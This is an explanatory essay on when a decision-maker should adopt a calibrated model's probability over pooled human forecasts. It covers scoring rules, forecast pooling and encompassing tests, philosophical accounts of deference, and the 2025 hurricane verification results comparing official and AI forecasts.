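# When overseers should defer to a calibrated model over aggregated human judgment

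## What does it mean to defer to a calibrated model?

People acting under uncertainty often have two estimates of the same thing, one a probability from a statistical or computational model and the other a figure pooled from several people's judgments. Meteorologists, psychologists and statisticians have worked for decades on how to score and merge such estimates. The problem of deference is deciding when the model's figure should simply replace the human one.

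Suppose a county emergency manager has to decide by evening whether to clear a campground beside a river. A flood model gives a 15% chance that the river will overflow overnight. Five people who know the river give 20%, 30%, 40%, 55% and 80%, which average to 45%. Clearing the site costs about a quarter of the loss it would prevent, so the manager should clear it whenever the chance of a flood is above 25%. The manager would let the campers stay based on the model's estimate, but would clear the site based on the panel's average or the 30% midpoint between the two.

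The manager is the overseer, the person or body that must act on an estimate and is responsible for the result. A "model" is any fixed procedure that turns inputs into an estimate, from a points score on a hospital form to a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text). Aggregated human judgment, or "the crowd", combines several people's estimates into one by averaging, taking the median, voting or trading.

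An overseer defers to a model when she adopts its estimate as her own and gives the human estimate no weight. She can believe the model is better without deferring to it. If she trusts it twice as much as a human panel, she may still combine the two estimates, giving the panel's a third of the weight. She overrides the model when she sets its estimate aside in a particular case, as when she normally follows a flood model but has heard tonight that logs are jamming under the bridge. Which course is right depends on whether the panel's estimate still carries information once the model's is known. The usual argument for deference, though, starts from the model's calibration, which is easier to check.

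### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives probability p happen in a share p of cases. For example, if a flood model is calibrated, the river should flood on about 15 of every 100 nights for which the model forecasts a 15% chance of flooding. A single night can't confirm or refute this, so checking calibration requires many forecasts. A reliability table groups the forecasts by stated probability and shows how often the event happened in each group.

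Take a town where it rains on 30 days in 100, and follow three forecasters there for 200 days (which keeps the counts whole).

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| B | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| B | 10% | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| C | 70% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| C | 30% | 150 | 15 | 10% |

A always forecasts the local base rate of rain. B distinguishes wet days from dry ones, though imperfectly. C sorts the days exactly as B does, but its probabilities are less extreme than they should be. A and B are both perfectly calibrated. Although C is not, the table shows that it is more useful than A for planning a picnic, because its forecasts help distinguish wet days from dry ones.

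A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing even less than A. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recall Foster and Rakesh Vohra's 1998 theorem that some procedures guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does. These procedures adjust to their own past errors and need no meteorology. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can therefore have a good reliability table, so calibration alone cannot justify deference.

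### The Brier score and honest reports

A better yardstick has been in use since 1950, when Brier, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. A misses by 0.7 on wet days and by 0.3 on dry ones, which gives 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. B misses by 0.1 nine times in ten and by 0.9 the tenth time, for a score of 0.09. C gets 0.13. (Brier's own formula added the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his figures are double the modern ones; for a forecaster in A's position he has 0.42.)

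Brier's worry was that forecasters could "play the system", choosing the report that scored best over the one they believed. Squaring the gap removes the temptation. If an expert believes the chance is q and reports r, her expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The expert can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between her forecast and the outcome, she could do better by feigning certainty. With a belief of 15%, she would expect a penalty of 0.255 for reporting 15% and only 0.15 for reporting zero. Under the Brier score, she expects a penalty of 0.1275 for reporting 15% and 0.15 for reporting zero.

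Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews many of them. The other one in common use is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Its penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Under any proper rule, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities ranks first in the long run. But two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. In practice both the model and the crowd are imperfect, so choosing a score means deciding which errors matter.

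The guarantee of honesty also assumes that forecasters care only about their average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes an analyst who is paid according to a quadratic score and believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Reporting 75% would pay 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% would pay 75 either way, and a cautious analyst may well prefer that. Some of the hedging in a human panel may therefore be a response to how its members are paid or ranked.

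### Where a good score comes from

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formula in its standard form:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Computing the parts starts with grouping the cases by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared distance between each stated probability and the frequency observed in its group. It measures miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. It measures how far the forecaster separates cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, here 0.3 × 0.7. It depends only on the weather, so it is the same for every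 forecaster.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

B's whole advantage over A is resolution. C has just as much of it and loses a third of the benefit through bad labels.

Miscalibrated labels are easy to repair. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always enforce reliability in principle, but cannot improve resolution. Anyone with C's record can turn C's forecasts into B's by reading 70% as 90% and 30% as 10%, but no such relabeling can turn A's forecasts into B's. The correction can also be made while the record is still accumulating. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier days with the same forecast improves the long-run score by the full amount lost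 to miscalibration, however erratic the weather is.

Calibration still matters to someone who has to act. With a threshold of 25%, the manager would clear the campground every day if she relied on C's raw forecasts, since even C's "dry" forecast is 30%. The same would happen with A's forecasts. An overseer who takes forecasts at face value needs them to be calibrated and to have resolution, since without resolution there is no point in asking for them.

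The same caution applies to crowds. In October 2026 the economist Tabarrok, in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, welcomed a study of about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The study found that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, though it also found systematic over- and underestimation in some consequential areas. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objected that calibration is the wrong test. In a sport without draws, a market that gave every team a 50% chance in every game would be perfectly calibrated but provide no information about who would win. Decker's logic is right, but the finding is still useful because it shows that users can take the platforms' prices more or less at face value. Calibration figures can't show how much those prices add to a base rate.

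### Pooling the human estimates

The panel's 45% depends on the choice to take the mean of the five estimates, whose median is 40%. If the most worried member had said 95% instead of 80%, the mean would have risen to 48%, but the median would have stayed at 40%. A prediction market is a third way to combine judgments. People trade a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens, and a price of 45 cents serves as a probability of 45%.

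*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a randomised comparison of these methods, with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Some participants traded in a market and others stated probabilities, alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities. But the team forecasts beat the market once the researchers weighted them by past performance and recalibrated them. So the result of comparing a model with humans can depend on who pooled the human forecasts.

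Pooling helps because individual errors partly cancel. If k people make errors of equal variance, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their average is the individual variance multiplied by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

If errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/k. If they are positively correlated, the variance never falls below a share ρ of one person's variance, however many people join. The group is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the same formula to voting, where a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1 is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

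Averaging does not remove errors that the judges share. If the manager's five advisers all formed their picture of the river during the same bad flood, asking five more people who lived through it will not help, and it may do harm because the larger panel will look more certain. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) works out a case with twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their judgments cuts random noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, but it reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. Judges can also come to share errors by talking to each other. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) cites experiments in which people's estimates converged after they saw one another's, which could worsen the crowd's performance.

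An election in August 2026 may be an example of a shared error. *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that two markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, both gave Francesca Hong roughly a 95% chance of winning the Democratic primary for governor. The polls also favoured her, but she lost. One such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, since about one in twenty of a calibrated forecaster's 95% favourites should lose. But anyone who counted the two markets and the polls as three separate confirmations was probably counting much the same evidence three times.

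### Extremizing

Averaged probabilities also tend to be too close to 50%, even when every contributor is calibrated. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* identifies two causes. First, probabilities are bounded. Someone whose best estimate is 97% can err downwards by a long way but upwards by only three points, so random error pulls the mean towards 50%, though not the median. Second, people who know they have seen only part of the evidence reasonably give less extreme forecasts, and both the mean and the median preserve that caution even when the group as a whole has seen nearly all the evidence.

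*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. An observer should now give probability 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin. Suppose two observers both report 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the right pooled answer is still 2/3. If they watched different flips of the same coin, it has landed heads twice, and the right answer is 4/5. The reports are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can give the right answer in both.

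Extremizing is the standard remedy. It converts the pooled probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and raises them to a power greater than one, which pushes the result towards 0 or 1. With a power of 2, the observers' 2/3 (odds of 2) becomes 4/5 (odds of 4), which is exactly right if they saw separate flips but overconfident if they saw the same one. Extremizing has improved scores in geopolitical tournaments, but someone has to choose the power, and a value that improves one group's forecasts can make another's worse. Its effect varies among language models too. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that their models' forecasts were too close to 50%, perhaps 60% where 85% was warranted, and that simple extremizing often brought large gains. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a fixed power of √3, about 1.73, made the Brier score of an ensemble of model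 forecasts 1.68% worse.

Extremizing can also move a pooled forecast in the wrong direction. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) sets out what each pooling formula assumes about the sources. When two calibrated reports start from the same base rate and rest on independent evidence, the correct step is to multiply their odds and then divide once by the odds of the base rate, which would otherwise count twice. From a base rate of 50%, two reports of 80% justify 94%. Suppose instead that the river floods on one such night in ten, and two advisers each say 45% on separate evidence. Both have moved a long way up from 10%, and the formula gives 86%. Routine extremizing with a power of √3 would lower their 45% to 41%, because it pushes forecasts away from 50% whatever the base rate. If both advisers relied on the same upstream gauge, the correct combined forecast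 would be 45%.

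## When does a model's estimate make the human one redundant?

In the campground example, the flood model gives a 15% chance that the river will overflow and the panel's average is 45%. The manager can ignore the panel only if the river floods on about 15% of the nights when the model gives 15%, whether the panel is calm or alarmed. If it floods more often when the panel is alarmed, the panel's estimate carries information that the model's lacks. With m for the model's probability, h for the panel's and Y for the flood, the condition for deference is

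P(Y | m, h) = P(Y | m) = m.

The equality on the left is the redundancy condition, which holds when learning h after m doesn't change the chance of a flood. The equality on the right is calibration. Relabeling the model's forecasts can repair a failure of calibration but not a failure of redundancy, because then the forecasts lack information that h contains.

### Why a better record is not enough

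A model with a better record than the humans doesn't necessarily make their estimate redundant, although its record is the common argument for replacing them. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) showed that this is true even when the model is superior in a very strong sense. The paper calls forecaster A "sufficient" for forecaster B if someone could imitate B's record by taking A's forecasts and randomly blurring them. If both are calibrated, A then scores at least as well as B under every proper scoring rule, and A's forecasts are at least as useful for every decision that depends on the event. B may still have something to add, because B is redundant only if A is sufficient for the two of them together, which is a stronger requirement.

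Suppose it rains in a town on half of all days. Over 800 days, a model always gives a 90% or 10% chance of rain, a panel always gives 80% or 20%, and both are calibrated. The model's Brier score is 0.09 and the panel's is 0.16. The panel could have got its score in two ways. It might have its own evidence and make errors that are independent of the model's, both among wet days and among dry days. Or it might look up the model's forecast and lean the same way on seven days in eight, chosen at random, and the opposite way on the rest.

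| Model | Panel | Rain if the panel has its own evidence | Rain if the panel copies the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 288 of 296 days (97%) | 315 of 350 days (90%) |
| 90% | 20% | 72 of 104 days (69%) | 45 of 50 days (90%) |
| 10% | 80% | 32 of 104 days (31%) | 5 of 50 days (10%) |
| 10% | 20% | 8 of 296 days (3%) | 35 of 350 days (10%) |

The copying panel is redundant because when the model gives a 90% chance of rain, it rains on 90% of those days whatever the panel forecasts. If the panel has its own evidence, an overseer who used both estimates well would lower her Brier score from 0.09 to 0.075. The panel's evidence could also change her decision. Suppose she acts whenever the chance of rain is above 25%, and the model gives 10% while the panel gives 80%. She should act if the panel has its own evidence, since the chance of rain is then 31%, but not if the panel has been copying,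 since the chance is still 10%.

The model's record is the same in both cases, and so is the panel's. In both, the model is better than the panel by the same margin and is "sufficient" for it. An overseer can't tell which case she is in by studying the two records separately, however long they are. As DeGroot and Fienberg point out, she needs the joint record, with both forecasts for the same days. However, if the panel is redundant, a calibrated model's record must be at least as good as the panel's.

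### Testing for redundancy

Economists have a test for this, which they call forecast encompassing. It takes a set of past cases and fits the regression

Y = α + β_m·m + β_h·h + error,

with Y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The model "encompasses" the panel if β_h is zero. For the panel with its own evidence, the 800 days give β_m = 0.83, β_h = 0.47 and α = −0.15. For the copying panel they give 1, 0 and 0.

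Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, compared this unrestricted version of the test with two shortcuts that economists often use. One forces the two coefficients to sum to one, and the other fixes the model's coefficient at one. Both can indicate added information where there is none if the forecasters make poor use of what they know. Many human forecasters do, so the unrestricted version is the better choice.

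The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists every quarter how likely it is that US output will fall. Clements and Harvey tested whether the average answer made a simple statistical model redundant, or the reverse. The model's only input was the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For the following quarter, each forecast added information to the other. For four quarters ahead, the model made the survey redundant, but not vice versa. Perhaps the economists knew things about the near future that interest rates don't reflect, but knew little of that kind about the following year. The result differed between the two horizons even with the same model and the same people, so an overseer has to run the test on the kind of question she faces.

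A zero coefficient is weaker evidence of redundancy than it looks. Downturns are rare, so a test on a short record can easily miss real information. The regression also detects only information that a weighted sum can use. Clements and Harvey (2011) found in *Combining probability forecasts* that whether one set of forecasts encompasses another can depend on how they are combined.

Their earlier paper contains a stranger case, in which people add information even though what they know is unrelated to what the model omits. Suppose a flood model uses the level of the river but not the rain still running off the hills. The panel knows only whether the dam upstream has released water, and forecasts a flood if it has. If the river is high and the dam has been open, the released water probably explains the level, so less rain is on its way than the model's forecast assumes. The panel's flood forecast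 should then lower the manager's estimate of the flood risk. Economists usually test only for a positive β_h, so they would miss this effect.

### How much weight should the humans get?

If the panel is not redundant, the overseer has to decide how far to move towards it. The classic answer comes from Bates and Granger (1969), who combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the mixture could have a lower squared error than either set. Suppose both estimates are unbiased, so that their errors average out to zero. The errors have standard deviations s_m and s_h and correlation r. If the humans get weight w and the model gets the rest, the expected squared error of the mixture is

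(1 − w)²·s_m² + w²·s_h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_m·s_h.

The value of w that makes this smallest is

w = (s_m² − r·s_m·s_h) / (s_m² + s_h² − 2r·s_m·s_h).

The humans get no weight when the correlation r equals s_m/s_h, because the numerator is then zero. For example, if s_m is 0.30 and s_h is 0.36, the model's squared error is 0.090 and the humans' is 0.130. The critical correlation is then 0.30/0.36, or about 0.83.

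| Correlation r | Best human weight | Squared error at the best weight | Squared error at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 28% | 0.083 | 0.087 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| 0.83 | 0% | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 0.90 | −29% | 0.088 | 0.104 |

The model is more accurate by the same amount in every row, but the right human weight runs from more than a quarter to less than zero. (A negative weight means that the human estimate is most useful as a gauge of the error the two have in common, as with the dam. Few overseers would have a long enough record to trust one.)

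For forecasts of yes-or-no events, r tends to be high even between forecasters who share no evidence, because both errors include the randomness of the outcome itself. If every sensible forecaster gives rain a 10% chance and it rains, they all miss by 0.9, however skilled or independent they are. In the 800-day example, the errors of the panel with its own evidence have a correlation of 0.48 with the model's errors. For the copying panel the correlation is 0.75, which equals the ratio of 0.30 to 0.40 at which the panel's weight falls to zero.

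The humans are redundant only if the correlation between their errors and the model's reaches s_m/s_h, the ratio of the model's typical error to theirs. A high correlation alone doesn't prove that they are. If the humans' typical error is twice the model's, a correlation of 0.5 is enough. If the two are equally accurate, the ratio is one, and the humans are redundant only if they make the same errors as the model. A lead in accuracy is therefore a real argument for deference only if it is large.

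In practice the overseer must estimate s_m, s_h and r from past cases, and the estimates are noisy. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", James Stock and Mark Watson's 2004 name for the finding that simple combinations keep beating more sophisticated ones and estimated "optimal" weights do badly. Many forecasters therefore settle for plain averages, but a plain average is a poor default when one side is clearly better. With the numbers above, the average beats the model alone only if r is below 0.65.

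Giving the human estimate a small weight is safer than giving it none. A weight of 10% lowers the squared error by about 0.004 if r is 0.60, and raises it by only 0.0004 if the humans are redundant. Past research on combining forecasts also supports including the humans. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* quotes Robert Clemen's 1989 review of the evidence, in which he called the results "virtually unanimous" in favour of combining.

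### Averaging probabilities and adding log-odds

Bates and Granger's weights sum to one, which suits estimates of a quantity such as passenger numbers but wastes information when the estimates are probabilities. In the 800-day example, the best such average gives the panel with its own evidence 24% of the weight and scores 0.082, although a better score of 0.075 was possible. When the model gives a 90% chance of rain and the panel gives 80%, no average of the two can exceed 90%, but it rains on 97% of those days.

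Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that this is a general defect of averaging, or "linear pooling". Any weighted average that gives some weight to each of two different calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated and underconfident. DeGroot and Fienberg had already given an extreme example, in which one forecaster is perfect and the other always gives the base rate. If the base rate of rain is 30%, the equal-weight average of their forecasts is 65% on days when it rains and 15% on days when it doesn't.

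A remedy is to pool on the scale of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds of the pooled estimate = a + b_m × (log-odds of m) + b_h × (log-odds of h).

Adding log-odds multiplies odds. With both b's set to one and a to zero, a model estimate of 90% (odds of 9) and a panel estimate of 80% (odds of 4) combine to give odds of 36, or 97%. If the panel's estimate is 20% instead, the combined odds are 2.25, or 69%. Both figures match the days in the table. For the copying panel, b_h should be zero. The constant a corrects for the base rate.

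This works because the b's don't have to sum to one. If they did, the pool would be a geometric average of the odds, and with equal weights 90% and 80% would give only 86%. An overseer with a joint record can estimate the b's by logistic regression, the usual regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Ranjan and Gneiting prefer to take the linear average and then recalibrate it with a flexible curve.

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) multiplies evidence in this way for people who name an answer without giving a probability. It counts how often people picked each label for each true category of image, and uses those frequencies to update the calibrated probabilities of an image classifier. On one set of images the classifier was wrong 6.1% of the time, the people 4.6%, and the combination 2.9%. On a harder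 set the figures were 11.1%, 10.0% and 6.6%. The less accurate party, here the model, was therefore far from redundant. A few labeled examples, sometimes only ten, were enough to set the method up.

The method assumes that, given the true category, people's errors are independent of the classifier's. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that this assumption fails as the model approaches the best possible use of the features it shares with the human, and that the combined forecast becomes increasingly miscalibrated as a result. They also cite a proof that no non-trivial fixed rule for combining calibrated predictors can guarantee a result at least as good as the worse predictor's, so it is still necessary to find out what the human and the model share, whichever rule is used.

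Their paper also shows when a model can't make the human estimate redundant. A doctor who has treated a patient for years may know things that no record contains. If those things help predict the outcome, a model trained only on the records can't recover the true probabilities. More records would improve the model's forecasts but wouldn't make the doctor's redundant.

### Treating the model as an expert

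Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking what it means to defer to someone rationally. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts from Haim Gaifman's 1988 idea that you treat a weather forecaster as an expert if, on learning her probability of rain, you adopt it as your own, whatever it is. In the notation used here, that is P(Y | m) = m. Elga observes that this means deferring both to the forecaster's information and to her judgment in using it.

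Suppose you have secretly been seeding the clouds. Your forecaster has perfect judgment and gives a 5% chance of rain, but you would be foolish to adopt her figure because she doesn't know about the seeding. Elga proposes treating her as a "guru", which means adopting the probability she would give if she knew.

A manager who has heard her panel is in the cloud-seeder's position. Before she hears the panel's estimate, calibration is enough for her to treat the model as an expert, but afterwards she needs the full redundancy condition, P(Y | m, h) = m. If that condition fails, Elga advises asking what the model's probability would be given the panel's estimate. Often there is no such probability, because a model such as a flood model may have no input for local opinion. A language model can produce one if someone puts the panel's estimate in the prompt, but this is a new forecasting procedure,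 and the old procedure's record doesn't show that the new one is calibrated. Elga himself thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, and says that if his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deference Done Better* that the rule "adopt the expert's probabilities" becomes inconsistent when the expert is unsure, as even a good one may be, that her own opinions are the ones to defer to. A popular amendment is to adopt the probabilities she would have if she learned that she was the expert, but this is too weak because it allows you to "defer" to someone you know to be wrong. In their example, you think two possibilities are equally likely, and the supposed expert always gives 80% to the false one. You still satisfy the amended rule, because if she learned that her own opinions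 were the expert's, she could work out which possibility was true.

On their alternative, you defer to an expert when you would rather base any decision on her probabilities than on your own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. When the deference covers only one question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, you can defer to her without believing her numbers. The timid forecaster C from the earlier example gives 70% on days when it rains 90% of the time. Someone who knows only the 30% base rate never loses by basing her decisions about rain on C's forecasts, and often gains, though she should believe 90% when C says 70%.

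This principle explains why calibration is the less important half of the condition for deference, but it is less useful for deciding whether the human estimate is redundant. An overseer who must choose in advance between the model and the panel with its own evidence should let the model settle every decision about rain. That changes once she has heard the panel's estimate of 80%. Suppose she acts whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the model gives 10%, deferring to the model means doing nothing, although the chance of rain given both estimates is 31%. The principle also compares the expert's probabilities only with her present ones, so it can favour the expert even when combining the two would be better than using either alone.

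### Replacing reasons or adding to them

A related dispute is about how an authority's judgment affects the reasons you already had. According to the "pre-emption" view, which Joseph Raz developed for practical authority and Linda Zagzebski for belief, the judgment replaces those reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) sets out the main argument for applying this view to AI systems, which is based on track records. If a system is reliably better than you are, the best way to reach the truth is to defer to it every time. Deferring only partly, such as by weighing your own evidence alongside its output, will make you less accurate.

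The claim that a more accurate model's estimate makes the human one redundant is false in general. If the model's root-mean-square error is 0.30, the humans' is 0.36 and the correlation between their errors is 0.60, giving the human estimate 28% of the weight lowers the expected squared error compared with using the model alone. The argument for redundancy assumes, without showing it, that the humans' reasons add nothing once the model's estimate is known.

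Pre-emption is much easier to defend when the overseer needs only a yes-or-no verdict. Kerrigan and colleagues note that a weighted vote between two labelers can never be more accurate than the better of them. In all four rows of the 800-day example, rain is more likely than not exactly when the model's forecast is above 50%, so an overseer who only has to call "rain" or "dry" can ignore even the panel that has its own evidence. The panel matters to an overseer who acts at a threshold of 25% or 75%. Much of pre-emption's intuitive appeal may come from picturing belief as yes or no.

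Lange rejects pre-emption on other grounds. An authority can overlook something a layperson knows, and people are likely to assume that the output of an opaque, impressive AI system already reflects their own reasons. They may also struggle to notice the system's errors, and a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained output is left with no reasons at all. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, which treats the output as one reason among others. He still recommends deferring by default, but the user should hold back if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has evidence the system plausibly did not use.

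Most of this fits the condition for deference. A question outside the validated domain or a history of errors is a reason to doubt the model's calibration, and evidence the system did not consider is a reason to doubt that the human estimate is redundant. Disagreement is harder to place. Lange counts it only when it comes from a comparably reliable source, and two equally accurate forecasters are indeed almost never redundant to each other. But the panel with its own evidence is clearly less reliable than the model, and its dissent still lowers the chance of rain from 90% to 69%. The copying panel is as reliable as that panel, yet its dissent doesn't change the chance of rain. Whether dissent matters depends on how often the event happened in past cases where the model and the panel disagreed.

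The total-evidence view is prone to counting the same evidence twice, as when the panel and the flood model both rely on the upstream gauge. Weighing all the evidence can mean giving the panel a weight of zero, in which case the view recommends the same estimate as pre-emption. The two views still differ over what happens to the panel next. Lange argues that treating a model's outputs as one reason among others preserves people's expertise. There is also a statistical reason to preserve it. A panel that has stopped making its own forecasts leaves no joint record of its forecasts and the model's, so the manager can't find out whether the panel is still redundant.

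## What do weather forecasters still add to their models?

Weather is the best-documented case of people and models estimating the same thing. Forecasters issue new forecasts every day, the outcomes arrive within hours or days, and public agencies score the results and publish them. One of these scores is a government performance target. It is the average distance between where an Atlantic storm turns out to be and where the US National Hurricane Center placed it two days earlier. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, put that error at 53.4 nautical miles for 2025, just missing the target of 52. (A nautical mile is about 1.85 km.)

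In the campground example the panel and the flood model worked separately, but weather forecasters look at the models first, so an official forecast combines the models with whatever else the forecaster knows. Comparing the official forecast with a model's forecast therefore measures what people add after seeing the model. A forecaster could always match the model by copying it, so if her forecasts are worse on average, she has departed from it too often or too far. Worse forecasts don't make her redundant, because she may have had useful information and given it too much weight.

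### Forecasters before AI models

In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), an early test of forecasters' calibration, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined more than 17,000 rain forecasts that Weather Service forecasters in Chicago had issued over four years. They found that it rained about as often as the forecasters had said it would.

Hurricane forecasters now do nearly as well with a rarer event. Every six hours they estimate the probability, in steps of ten percentage points, that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone (the general term for tropical storms and hurricanes). Cangialosi and colleagues found that the 664 Atlantic forecasts of 2025 were generally well calibrated for the next 48 hours. For the next seven days, cyclones formed more often than forecasts of 10% to 30% implied.

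*Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics* (2005), by Jeffrey Baars and Clifford Mass, compares human forecasters with the models that forecasters consult. "Model output statistics" are regressions that use a weather model's past errors at a place to turn its raw output into a local forecast. Over a year of same-day comparisons of temperature and rain forecasts for 29 US locations, a simple average of three such products matched or beat the human forecasters almost everywhere. An average weighted by past performance did better still. The forecasters did best relative to the models on the first day ahead and when temperatures were far from normal.

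David Novak and colleagues reached a similar result in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014). For an inch or more of rain in the next day, the human forecasts improved on two American models by 20% to 40% and on the European model by 5% to 15%. But the human forecasts didn't beat the best ensemble guidance available at about the same time after a statistical procedure had removed that guidance's biases and adapted it to local detail.

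What forecasters added therefore depended on the model they were compared with. They clearly improved on raw model output, but much of this gain probably came from correcting known biases and weighing several models against each other, which statistical methods could do at least as well. Forecasters still did better than those methods in the near term and in unusual conditions, perhaps because they had fresher observations or recognised something that a regression fitted to ordinary days would miss.

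### The 2025 hurricane season

The Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each active storm every six hours, giving the position of the storm's centre and its strongest sustained wind at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, analysts reconstruct each storm's path and strength. They count a forecast only if the storm was a tropical cyclone both when the Center issued the forecast and at the time it was for. In 2025 the Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts, with a mean position error that grew from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours.

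Cangialosi and colleagues score forecasters and models on the same set of forecasts, so skipping a difficult storm can't improve a score. They also use only model output that the forecasters could have seen in time. If a model run finishes after the official forecast goes out, they use the previous run and shift it to match the storm's current position and strength.

The season was the first in which the Center used AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, in its live forecasting. Traditional models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, while Google's learned from past weather. Google's model was trained on global weather data and observations of past cyclones, according to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026). The Center scored the mean of the model's ensemble, a set of runs that differ slightly to represent uncertainty. The table gives mean position errors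 in nautical miles. The "corrected consensus" is a blend of models that weights them by past performance and tries to remove their biases.

| Basin | Forecast | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | Official | 20.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic | Google | 19.6 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Atlantic | Corrected consensus | 20.5 | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
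| Eastern Pacific | Official | 18.0 | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific | Google | 18.3 | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Eastern Pacific | Corrected consensus | 17.9 | 26.3 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 121.3 |

(The official Atlantic errors differ a little from the season's overall figures because Google's model wasn't available for the first two Atlantic storms. It also missed the first five in the eastern Pacific.)

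Cangialosi and colleagues write that Google's model "slightly" outperformed the official forecast in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours. The lead was larger than that suggests when measured in nautical miles, with the model's errors 15% to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. The lead looks smaller on the Center's usual scale, which measures skill as the percentage reduction in error compared with a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent motion and the behavior of past storms. Relative to the baseline's 48-hour error of 191 nautical miles, the official forecast had a skill of 74% and Google's model 78%.

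In the eastern Pacific, the model was more accurate than the official forecast from 36 hours on, by 6% at 48 hours and 27% at 96. Its four-day forecast was nearly as accurate as the official three-day one. This roughly fits the statement in Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that the model can give an extra day of warning. In the Atlantic, the gain was closer to half a day up to 72 hours, and by 120 hours the official forecast was more accurate. The results for the longest forecasts are the least certain because there were only 59 matched cases at 120 hours in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and many were successive forecasts for the same storm, which tend to share errors.

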